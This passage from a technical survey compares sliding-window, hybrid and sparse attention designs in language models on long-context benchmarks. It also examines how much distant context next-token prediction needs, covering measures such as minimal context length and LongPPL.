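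Models with the same ratio of windowed to full-attention layers can also perform very differently on long-context tasks. MRCR tests whether a model can pick out one of several near-identical items in a long conversation. With eight such items in 128,000 tokens, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.4 and its predecessor Gemma 3 27B scored 13.5, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Both have five windowed layers for each full one, but they differ in other ways, including that Gemma 4 reasons in writing before it answers. Google DeepMind did not release a Gemma 4 with full attention throughout, so these scores don't show how much the windows lower performance.

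### A 512-token window with a compressed memory

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison at Apple in *RATTENTION* to find out how small the window could get. Earlier hybrids often used a window of 4,096 tokens, which saves no memory on prompts of that length or shorter. With a window of 1,024 tokens, three quarters of the layers in Apple's hybrid would each store a quarter as much for a 4,096-token prompt, saving 56% overall.

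Their design adds a second path to each windowed layer. Tokens that leave the window go into a matrix S of fixed size, through linear attention, a form of attention that replaces the stored keys and values with running sums:

S_t = S_{t−1} + φ(k_t)ᵀ v_t

output_t = norm(window attention over the last w tokens) + norm(φ(q_t) S_{t−w−1})

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, φ is a softmax applied to the vector, and norm rescales each part before the sum. The subscript t−w−1 limits the matrix S to tokens outside the window. S blends all of these tokens into a fixed size, but exact details are hard to recover from it. Every fourth layer still has full attention, or 14 of the 56 layers in the 3-billion-parameter model and 10 of the 40 in the 12-billion-parameter model. RAttention therefore gets information from beyond its 512-token window through S and the full-attention layers.

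The table compares it with full attention and with hybrids that use plain windows. The first scores are averages over nine short tasks, such as commonsense and trivia questions. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by five solved examples. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, each preceded by eight.

| Size and training length | Attention | Nine short tasks | MMLU | GSM8K |
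| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, 4,096 tokens | Full | 62.0 | 56.7 | 34.2 |
| | Plain window, 2,048 | 62.0 | 55.7 | 29.5 |
| | Plain window, 512 | 62.0 | 55.5 | 28.0 |
| | RAttention, 512 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 33.7 |
| 12B, 8,192 tokens | Full | 62.7 | 52.4 | 36.7 |
| | Plain window, 4,096 | 62.6 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| | Plain window, 2,048 | 62.2 | 48.6 | 33.3 |
| | RAttention, 512 | 62.7 | 52.9 | 37.4 |

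RAttention with a 512-token window matches full attention here, but the average over the short tasks barely tests the claim, because every design scores about the same on it. In another set of 12B models, shrinking RAttention's window to 32 tokens, about 24 words, left that average at 62.8, against 62.9 for full attention. Only the prompts with many solved examples separate the designs, and those differences are noisy. Among the plain 3B hybrids, a window of 1,024 beat one of 2,048 by 3.4 points on GSM8K, which window size can't plausibly explain. In the 12B series, RAttention's GSM8K score went from 29.6 to 29.3, 26.6, 30.9 and 26.6 as the window was halved repeatedly from 512 tokens to 32.

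Wang and colleagues also tested their 3B models on RULER, a set of artificial tasks in which the model must find planted facts, follow chains of variable assignments or count words in a long text. The models had trained only on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. At that length RAttention averaged 80.8 and full attention 80.4. At 8,192 tokens RAttention got 66.3, while full attention fell to 2.9. Developers normally train a model further on long texts before they release it, so this drop is weak evidence about finished models with full attention, but the comparison suggests that the compressed path is useful. RAttention also did better on RULER with a window of 512 than with 1,024. Wang and colleagues think that a smaller window forces the model to learn to use what lies outside it, much as Cabannes and colleagues found with their recurrent hybrids.

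### Windows in every layer, without retraining

At Microsoft, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues went further and removed full attention altogether. They took eleven existing models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and, without further training, let each token attend to only 64 tokens, the first four of the text and the most recent ones. Scores collapse without the first four, which are "attention sinks" where models put a lot of attention that they have no other use for.

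The windowed models kept 99.0% of the original scores on average across six short benchmarks, and 93.2% on MMLU alone. For QwQ-32B, the table lists identical original and windowed scores on all six benchmarks, which looks like a copying error, but excluding that model only lowers the MMLU figure to 92.5%.

The paper's title refers to a comparison with models that other researchers had converted to linear attention, often with millions or billions of tokens of extra training. Sliding windows without extra training had the best average in 9 of 11 cases. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left out hybrids with some full-attention layers, so the title's claim does not cover Gemma 4 or RAttention.

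The short benchmarks only require the model to assign a probability to each possible answer. The results are very different when it has to write out a solution or read a long input. The RULER and LongBench inputs in the table are at most 16,000 tokens long. LongBench tests question answering and summarization on long documents.

| Model and test | Full attention | Window 64 | Window 128 | Window 256 | Window 512 |
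| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 50.8 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 41.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER | 98.9 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RULER | 98.6 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LongBench | 36.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 17.2 |

Maths problems are short, but with a 64-token window the question soon falls outside the window as the model writes its working. With a 512-token window, the Llama model scores nearly as well as it does with full attention. Both windows are too small for RULER.

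In these models, distant information can reach the current token only by passing from one window to the next across layers. The four sink tokens can't carry it, because tokens in a text generator can't attend to later tokens, so the sinks hold information only from the opening of the text. With 32 layers and a window of 512 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B can in theory use information from about 16,000 tokens back. Yet it found a single fact planted in 4,096 tokens only 19 to 23% of the time, depending on the version of the test, against essentially 100% with full attention. If the facts were spread evenly, about one in eight lay inside the final window anyway, so passing information between windows added little.

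*Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection that these models were never trained to use a relay. It describes a model of 345 million parameters, trained from scratch on texts of 8,192 tokens with a 512-token window in every layer. Exercises in finding planted facts made up 5% of its training examples. At the length it was trained on, this model found a single fact 18% of the time, while the same model with full attention found it every time. This is the best evidence here that stacked windows alone are a poor way to retrieve something specific from far back, at least in a small model. The result doesn't bear on hybrids, which can use their full-attention layers for retrieval.

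### What MiniMax found when it tried to save

MiniMax, the best-known critic of the hybrids, has a commercial stake in the question. It published its comparisons after releasing M2 with full attention in every layer, and it released its technical report in May 2026 while promoting a different attention design for its next model, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Evidence that fixed windows fail helps it promote both models. But full attention is expensive to run, so MiniMax also had a good reason to want the windows to work.

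*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an earlier hybrid model that combined full attention with a kind of linear attention, not sliding windows. The hybrid had appeared to match full attention on MMLU, BBH reasoning puzzles, MATH competition problems and LongBench, but its weakness in multi-hop (multi-step) reasoning became clear only at a larger scale. MiniMax later built substitute tests for this weakness, but doubts that they predict performance on larger models or new kinds of task. The report gives no scores for any of this, so readers cannot check the account.

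The second story is about sliding windows and comes with numbers. MiniMax converted a model of M2's size into hybrids by continuing its pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It varied the ratio of layers, the position encoding and the sink tokens, and also tried mixing windowed and full attention within a layer. Every variant got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. The report compares one hybrid with full attention after pretraining:

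| Test | What it involves | Full attention | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| HELMET ICL | Learning a task from many examples in the prompt | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| RULER 32K CWE | Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER 32K MQ | Finding several planted facts in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
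| RULER 128K CWE | The same word task in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER 128K MQ | The same planted-fact task in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB K-e (BLEURT) | Translating from Kalamang, a rare language, with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB e-k (ChrF) | Translating into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The same pair of models is 15 to 18 points apart on translation from a book and on counting words in 128,000 tokens, although the first two rows show little or no loss from the windows. Counting words is an artificial task, but translation is closer to real work because the model has to look up vocabulary and grammar in a text that it can't know from its training.

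MiniMax then fine-tuned the models and compared them on reasoning and on work as agents:

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
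| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA-103 (tasks for a general assistant) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid is ahead on four tests, level on one and behind on seven. MiniMax's reading is that it did significantly worse where the context exceeded 32,000 tokens, about 80 pages, and that the differences below that length were mixed and small. The table does not list the context length of each test, so it can't confirm where the line falls. (An agent that regularly replaced its record with a short summary would cross the line less often.)

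The individual gaps are also less impressive than they look. The hybrid lost by two of 103 tasks on GAIA-103, and both models answered 26 of 30 AIME questions correctly. The hybrid won the retail test by 5.2 points, a larger margin than its loss on software repair. Its largest loss, on the telecom test, was 13 of 114 tasks, only about twice the sampling error. The fine-tuning results fit MiniMax's account but would not establish it alone. The results at 128,000 tokens are much stronger evidence.

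Those results probably overstate how much windows hurt a model designed for them. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by M2's pretraining lead, Sun, explains that attention patterns such as retrieval heads, the parts of a model that fetch relevant text from far back, form early in pretraining and that further training can hardly change them. If a conversion puts a window on a layer that holds such a head, the head stops working, and Sun considers it nearly impossible to find and spare all of them. Gemma 4 and Apple's models never had this problem because they used windows from the start. MiniMax's tables also omit the hybrid's window size and ratio, so it is unclear whether Gemma's design would have done better.

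Apple's and MiniMax's findings hardly contradict each other. Apple trained its hybrids from scratch, added a compressed memory, and mostly tested them on texts within their training length of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. MiniMax converted an existing model and found little harm until texts were much longer than that.

### Choosing which tokens to attend to

MiniMax replaced full attention in its next model, M3, with a method described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The layer divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small component scores every block for its relevance to the current token and keeps the best 16, always including the token's own block. Ordinary attention then runs over those 2,048 tokens. MiniMax reports that, with a million tokens of context, M3 needs a twentieth of M2's computation per token.

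Selective attention uses no more tokens than Muse Glimmer's window holds, but they can come from anywhere in the text. To test whether this matters, Lai and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter pilot model with a sliding window of the same total size, which also kept the first block of the text. On records of agents at work, the windowed model predicted the next token worse than the selective one throughout training. The paper presents the result only as a graph, and the test includes no hybrid with full-attention layers. Still, the comparison separates how much earlier text a token needs from where that text is, which window experiments usually confuse. A token may need only a small amount of earlier text at a time, and that text may not be the nearest.

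The budget is also less restrictive than it sounds. Each of the 41 layers in the 109-billion-parameter test model makes four separate selections, so the model could in principle consult about 336,000 tokens' worth of selections for every token it writes.

### What a tie depends on

If a prompt and its answer together fit inside the window, a windowed layer does the same calculation as a full-attention layer. Gemma 4's window holds two and a half pages of text, more than most exam questions take up. Equal scores for windowed and full-attention models on such questions can show that training with windows did not harm the model in general, but they are not evidence of how well it uses distant text.

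Ties near the top or bottom of a scale are equally uninformative. MiniMax's models both scored 99 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, where the test was too easy to reveal a loss. In the Microsoft experiments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.5 on LongBench-v2 with full attention and 24.5 with a 512-token window, but both scores are about what guessing would produce, since the benchmark offers four choices per question.

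Models can also score about the same on short tests and differ widely on long ones for reasons unrelated to windows. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained three hybrids of 3 billion parameters, each with 512-token windows and one full-attention layer in four. An attention layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. The models differed only in whether their full-attention layers had 32 narrow heads, 16 medium ones or 8 wide ones, with the same total size. In that order, they averaged 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5 on eight short tasks, and 48.3, 51.8 and 58.5 on RULER over lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. They trained each of these models only once. Wide heads also scored highest in smaller models trained three times each, but the scores varied so much between runs that the size of the advantage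 is uncertain.

After extra training on long texts, the version of MiniMax's 109-billion-parameter model that selects 2,048 tokens to attend to scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the version with full attention scored 72.0. This tie is informative because RULER can distinguish a weak long-range mechanism from a strong one at that length, as it did when MiniMax's windowed hybrid lost 18 points on one RULER task and 6 on another. On HELMET, another long-context benchmark, the selective version scored 45.9 and the full-attention version 46.5. The selective version was 2.1 points behind on HELMET's retrieval tasks, and Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work. These results are good evidence that a model can do without attending to everything at once, but not that the tasks are local, because the selective version chose its tokens from the whole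 text.

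## How much context the next token needs

Removing the distant part of a text usually raises perplexity only a little, which fits the view of Vakilian and colleagues that language itself is mostly local. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few may depend heavily on distant text even if the rest do not need it at all.

### Early measurements

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, trained recurrent models on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia, then limited their input to the most recent n tokens. Perplexity was within 1% of its best value with 150 tokens of newspaper text or 250 of Wikipedia, so the researchers put the useful context at about 200 tokens. The amount varied widely between words. Determiners such as "the" needed only the last ten tokens, frequent words no more than 50, and infrequent words more than 200.

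Khandelwal and colleagues also altered the distant text instead of removing it. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing it with random words did. The models evidently used distant text as a rough indication of topic. This result may reflect the limits of recurrent memory more than the nature of language, since shuffling would not affect a model that cannot store the order of distant words.

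The limit is higher for transformers. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a transformer with 490 million parameters and a context window of 8,192 tokens. Most of its layers used local attention, and the top two let a token attend to similar tokens anywhere in the text. On 220,000 tokens sampled from old books, perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the most distant tokens hardly changed perplexity.

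Some tokens benefited from more distant text. About one in ten tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the model kept getting better at predicting these as its context grew to the full 8,000 tokens. In one novel it had to predict the number in the heading "Chapter V", when the previous heading, "Chapter IV", was 2,300 tokens back. Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the correct number by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000. The gains from distant text were larger for novels than for magazines and textbooks.

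Sun and colleagues concluded that long-context language models do not use the information in distant text. But perplexity would also stay flat as context grows if books contained little useful distant information.

### Minimal context length

Vakilian and colleagues measured the need one token at a time. For a text s and its actual next token t, they define the minimal context length as the smallest number ℓ that meets two conditions when the model sees only the last ℓ tokens of s:

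- the model ranks t first among all possible next tokens;
- the probability of t is at least 0.2 higher than that of the runner-up.

The researchers used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B) and six data sets. Three data sets had shorter documents (Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages), which they cut to 1,000 tokens. The other three had US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They took 100 positions from each of 100 documents, for 10,000 cases per data set, and kept only those where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently given the full context.

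For each case they then showed the model only the last 32 tokens. If it failed, they lengthened the window by 16 tokens at a time in the shorter documents and by 64 in the long ones, until the model met both conditions.

In 75 to 80% of cases, the model needed at most the last 96 tokens, or about a quarter of a page. The pattern was similar for Wikipedia pages in seven other languages, medical and mathematical texts, computer code, and another model's written reasoning. The researchers also checked whether the result came from splitting words into tokens, since the end of a long word is easy to guess from its beginning. Whole words and word endings had nearly the same distribution of minimal context lengths.

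The remaining cases are not negligible. In the long documents, the number of cases fell slowly as the minimal length ℓ grew, roughly as ℓ to the power −1.5 to −2. If that curve holds across the whole range and a quarter of cases need more than 96 tokens, roughly 2 to 6% need more than 1,000.

### Problems with the measure

The selection of cases favours short contexts because it leaves out tokens that a model gets wrong by failing to use distant evidence. A better model would get some of these tokens right, which would add them to the sample. Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters gave similar distributions, which is reassuring, but all three are small by current standards.

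Stopping at the first success also lets lucky guesses count as evidence that a short window is enough. Suppose the last page of the water company's report says "The worst leakage was again in the", and the next word is "north". The preceding sentences happen to mention only the northern region, so with 32 tokens the model gives "north" a probability of 45% and "south" 25%. Both conditions are met, so the minimal length is 32. With the leakage table from page 12 in view, the model might give "north" 95%, but the minimal length would still be 32. It would also still be 32 if the model predicted a different word at 96 tokens, because the search stops before trying that window.

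Some of the longer minimal lengths may err in the opposite direction and overstate how much text is needed. The models learned to predict with the whole text available, so hiding most of it may worsen their predictions in ways that a model trained on short windows would avoid.

Vakilian and colleagues introduced a second measure that doesn't depend on one actual word. It is the shortest context that keeps the model's probabilities for all the likely next tokens close to those it gives with the full context. They measured the difference between the two distributions as a Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they diverge. By this standard, far fewer cases are local. The figures are for LLaMA-3.

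| Documents | Window | Enough to predict the actual next token | Enough to match the full-context probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia pages | 64 tokens | 78.2% | 31.7% |

With a stricter threshold, the distribution of lengths flattened, and in some settings it became U-shaped, with many cases needing either very little context or nearly all of it. The researchers traced the U-shape mainly to short sequences, where "nearly all" of the context may be under 200 tokens, so it isn't strong evidence of long-range dependencies. The effect was weaker in long documents.

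Text more than 96 tokens back affects either a quarter or almost two thirds of the cases from government reports, depending on the measure. Neither figure shows how large the effect is. A distant passage might make the model certain of a name, or might only make "large" slightly more likely than "big", and the second measure can count both. Text 96 tokens back is also often just in the previous paragraph.

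### Why the average must look local

There is also a mathematical reason to expect distant text to help little on average, even in a text full of long-range dependencies. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that a predictor with a short memory must do well on average if the past and future of a text share limited information.

The argument is easiest to follow with two ideal readers who know the statistics of the language perfectly. Anna has read the text from the beginning, and Ben opens it at some point in the middle. Both predict every token from there on. Let g_j be the number of bits by which Ben's average loss exceeds Anna's on a token when he has read j tokens. Whenever Ben does worse than Anna, the token tells him something that she already knew from the earlier text. He cannot learn more in this way than the earlier text reveals about the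 rest. If that amount is E bits, then

g_0 + g_1 + … + g_n ≤ E

An ideal reader never does worse on average with more context, so Ben's disadvantage can only shrink, and g_n is the smallest of these n + 1 terms. It follows that

g_n ≤ E / (n + 1)

A model that sees only the last n tokens loses, on average, at most I/n bits per token, where I is the mutual information between the past and future of the text. If the past and future of a novel share 1,000 bits, a model with a 10,000-token window loses at most 0.1 bits per token, or about 7% in perplexity. The bound is the same whether those 1,000 bits come from the previous chapter or the first page.

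The bound requires E to be finite and applies to the best possible predictor for a given window. A trained model adds its own errors, and learning such a predictor may take an impractical amount of data. The bound limits the average over all positions, not the loss on any single token. The short derivation above assumes that the statistics of the text are the same throughout. The proof by Sharan and colleagues does not need this assumption, but it gives the slightly looser bound E/n.

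The researchers regard this as good news for uses such as financial forecasting or reading scanned text, where average error is what matters. For natural language they interpret it as a warning, because a model can have a low average error without following the plot. They suggest judging models on chosen tokens, or giving more credit for less common ones.

Suppose that distant text is useless for predicting 99% of tokens and improves the prediction of each of the other 1% by 5 bits. That gain multiplies a token's probability by 32, enough to raise it from 3% to 96%. But the average gain is only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 bits per token, so losing all the distant text raises perplexity by only about 3.5% (2^0.05 ≈ 1.035). Perplexity rose by slightly more than that when Xiong and colleagues removed window overlap.

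In the 20,000-token annual report, the 1% would be 200 tokens. These might be the names, amounts and dates that refer back to earlier pages, the details a reader would ask about. A model limited to nearby text would get almost all of them wrong and still have nearly the same perplexity as one that could use the whole report.

The same 0.05 bits could also come from a tiny gain on every token, for example because more text gives a better idea of the author's style. Telling the two apart requires the distribution of gains, which Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) examined in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In web text and Wikipedia, the average loss was still falling at 10,000 characters of context, or about 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off in the web text. Poems seemed to reach a plateau.

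As the context grew, the model became almost certain of the next token in a growing share of cases and slightly less uncertain about the rest. These two effects contributed roughly equally to the average improvement. Scheibner and colleagues see the continuing fall in uncertainty as evidence of direct dependencies across thousands of characters. They mention that all the words might instead depend on something like a common topic, which the model identifies more precisely as it reads on.

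They also tracked one of the models, with 1.7 billion parameters, through its training. Its predictions from short contexts soon became almost as good as they would ever be, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. An undertrained model could therefore make language look more local than it is. This may partly explain why the apparent limit moved from 200 tokens in 2018 to 2,000 in 2021.

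E may not be finite. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used language models with up to 70 billion parameters to estimate how much information a stretch of text shares with the equally long stretch that follows it. They report that this shared information grows as C^β, where C is the length of each stretch and β is between 0 and 1, and that distant text carries some information at every length they measured. If so, the total E has no upper limit, and the simple form of the bound constrains nothing.

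The argument still works if E counts only what the past shares with the next n + 1 tokens. The bound then falls as n^(β−1). Lufkin and colleagues cite an earlier study that put β between about 0.57 and 0.76. With β = 0.6, a context ten times as long reduces the bound by 60%, compared with 90% for a fixed E. The average benefit of more text would still shrink, but slowly and with no cutoff.

### Perplexity on the tokens that depend on distant text

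The obvious fix is to leave out the tokens that do not need distant text when calculating perplexity. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, first showed that this could work on LongEval, a test in which the model must find a given line in a long list and report the number on it. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the list. As the list length varied, perplexity on the number closely followed the model's accuracy, but perplexity on the other tokens did not.

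Ordinary text has no marked answers, so they use a strong reference model to find the relevant tokens. The model computes the probability of each token x twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if

log P(x | all) − log P(x | last 4,096) > 2 and log P(x | all) > −2

A key token is one that the distant text makes at least 7.4 times as likely, with a final probability above 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that stay hard to predict whatever the context. LongPPL is the model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. On LongEval, the two conditions together separated the number from the rest of the answer with 98.2% accuracy, against 85.6% for the first condition alone. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition.

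Fang and colleagues then computed ordinary perplexity and LongPPL for a range of long-context models on 50 government reports, and compared both with scores on three benchmarks with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The table gives the correlations. A useful measure should have a correlation close to −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
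| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, reference model with 72 billion parameters | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, reference model with 8 billion parameters | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |
| All tokens, weighted by their gain from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |

Ordinary perplexity did not predict which model would do better on long inputs. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) similarly found that LLaMA2, which can read only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models with much longer windows. LongPPL predicted the results well, even when computed on government reports unrelated to the benchmarks. This is good evidence that perplexity fails because it averages over all tokens, not because predicting the next token is the wrong test.

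LongPPL has the same weakness as the filter in the study by Vakilian and colleagues. A token becomes a key token only if the reference model can use the distant text to predict it, so LongPPL never scores a token that depends on a chain of facts no current model can follow. It therefore measures how close a model comes to the reference model and cannot reveal a long-range need that both miss. It also stops working when a model acts as its own reference.

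The score is also unstable, and sometimes extremely high, on texts with fewer than ten key tokens, according to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which skips such texts. Selecting key tokens appears to do harm on short inputs. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways of writing out the reasoning for a problem, two versions of LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

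Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, used LongPPL to track models through extra training on texts of 32,000 tokens. LongPPL improved smoothly across 109 combinations of model size and amount of training, and a curve fitted to smaller models predicted the results for larger ones to within 2% on a logarithmic scale. In a model of 1.22 billion parameters, RULER scores rose as LongPPL improved, with no clear sign of levelling off after about 100 billion tokens. After further training, the gains also carried over to tests of long-context understanding and work as an agent. Because more training improves many abilities at once, this is weaker evidence for LongPPL than the comparison between models. The results do suggest that models miss some long-range ability when developers stop this stage early.

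### Giving those tokens more weight in training

If weighting all tokens equally hides the need for distant text in the score, it may also keep a model from learning to use that text, because the training loss is the same average. LongCE, a training loss from Fang and colleagues, instead weights each token by the ratio of its probability given the full text to its probability given only the last 4,096 tokens, capped at 5. The model being trained computes this ratio itself, which adds about 80% to the computation needed for training.

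They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on texts of 32,000 tokens with each loss. The table gives the scores after 200 steps. The first two rows use the same books but different ways of extending the model's position encoding.

| Training texts | LongBench, equal weights → LongCE | LongEval, equal weights → LongCE | RULER, equal weights → LongCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books, first encoding | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
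| Books, second encoding | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
| Scientific papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |

The new loss helped in every case, but by very different amounts. The gains on LongBench, which has more realistic tasks, were about a point. The LongEval scores are all even percentages, which suggests about 50 questions, so the jump from 24 to 46 is only a little more than twice the sampling error. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B, a newer model, improved from 25.5 to 32.9 on a version of LongBench after 200 steps with LongCE, and to 29.1 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

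*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) illustrates how the need for context varies by token, using a sentence from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The sentence names the character Melquíades, last mentioned some 10,000 tokens earlier, so a model with 8,000 tokens of context cannot see any earlier use of the name. In the paper's schematic example, a longer context roughly triples the probability of "Mel" and raises that of the next fragment, "qu", from about 53% to 98%. It does not raise the probability of "of", the word just before the name.

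Their weights depend on the absolute difference between the two predictions. They extended Llama-3 8B from a context of 8,000 tokens to 32,000 by training it on books, and compared several ways of setting the weights. Some versions trained only on the tokens with the largest differences, and others trained on all tokens with unequal weights. The short-context prediction came from either the model itself or a frozen copy of the original. They used MMLU, the set of exam questions, to test whether the model kept its ability on short inputs.

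| Weights | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Top 20% of tokens only, model scores itself | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| All tokens, model scores itself | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 |
| Top 40% of tokens only, frozen copy scores | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| All tokens, frozen copy scores | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 |

The largest gain on LongBench came with a loss of 3.2 points on MMLU. When the model scores itself, the long and short contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of each text, so those tokens have a difference of zero and the sparse version never trains on them. The frozen copy avoids this problem, but the gains from training on the top tokens then shrink to less than a point on each long-context benchmark. Helm and colleagues did not test contexts of 128,000 tokens or more because of the cost.

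These gains are much smaller than the improvement in correlation that Fang and colleagues achieved by scoring only key tokens. Finding the tokens that depend on distant text is apparently easier than training a model to predict them. This may be because a model trained with equal weight on every token already learns much of what it can from the books, or because most key tokens are repeated names and numbers, which are useful practice for retrieval but not for harder tasks.

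Models can use some of this unused ability without further training. Vakilian and colleagues compared a model's next-token probabilities given the full text with those given only the last 32 tokens. Where the two differed enough, they raised the probabilities of the tokens that the full text had made more likely. This improved the average F1 by 1.2 to 9.6 points in all 11 comparisons they could run across three question-answering data sets and four models. The models had evidently taken in distant information but given it too little weight, as one would expect if training on mostly local tokens had biased them toward nearby text.

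## Shortening the input: truncation that removes evidence and truncation that keeps it

One way to find out how much of a long input a task needs is to shorten the input and score the model again. Xiong and colleagues did a version of this when one of their retrieval models could use only the first block of each article. If the score holds, the missing text seems unnecessary, and if it falls, the task seems to need a long context. But a cut can remove both evidence, which lowers the score, and distractors, which may raise it, and the experimenter sees only the net change.

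### A word that the last sentence doesn't give away

Human readers can show that a text matters without relying on a model's ability to use it. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea in a test where readers guess the last word of passages from unpublished novels. One passage ends "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a", which many words could complete. In the preceding lines, a couple recall their fear of losing a baby, which points to "miscarriage".

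The team selected the passages in three steps:

1. Four language models scored each passage, and the researchers discarded it if any model gave the last word a probability of 0.00175 or more.
2. One person, and then a second, had to guess the exact word from the whole passage.
3. Up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them found the word, the passage was out.

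Roughly 8% of the passages shown to people got past both readers of the whole passage. About half of those were removed at the third step, which left about one in 25. So the last sentence was often enough, even after the language models had screened out the easiest cases.

None of the language models the team then tested got more than 1% of the 10,022 surviving passages right, although the best one guessed about a fifth of the words in unfiltered passages from the same novels. The scores are low partly because the first step removed words that similar models found likely. The evidence that these passages need more than one sentence comes from the human readers, who could guess the word only when they saw the rest of the passage.

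The average LAMBADA passage is 75 tokens long, which would fit inside a 128-token attention window, and in more than 80% of passages the missing word appears earlier. LAMBADA therefore tests dependencies between sentences, not long-range ones, but the same comparison works at any length.

### Answers from memory

A model may also answer a question without the document because the document, or the fact, was in its training data. The usual control is to ask the question without any of the text. In *LongBench* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored 4.7 without the text on NarrativeQA, whose questions are about stories, but 31.7 on HotpotQA, whose questions are about facts from Wikipedia. *LongBench* suggests subtracting the score without the text from the score with it.

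Comparing a model's scores with and without the documents also shows how far a shorter input could lower its score. On *LongBench v2* (2024), five models scored between 25.8% and 33.1% without the documents, where guessing would give 25%. Adding the documents raised GPT-4o from 33.1% to 50.1%, but GLM-4-9B only from 26.2% to 30.2%. Truncation could therefore hardly lower GLM-4-9B's score, whatever the questions require.

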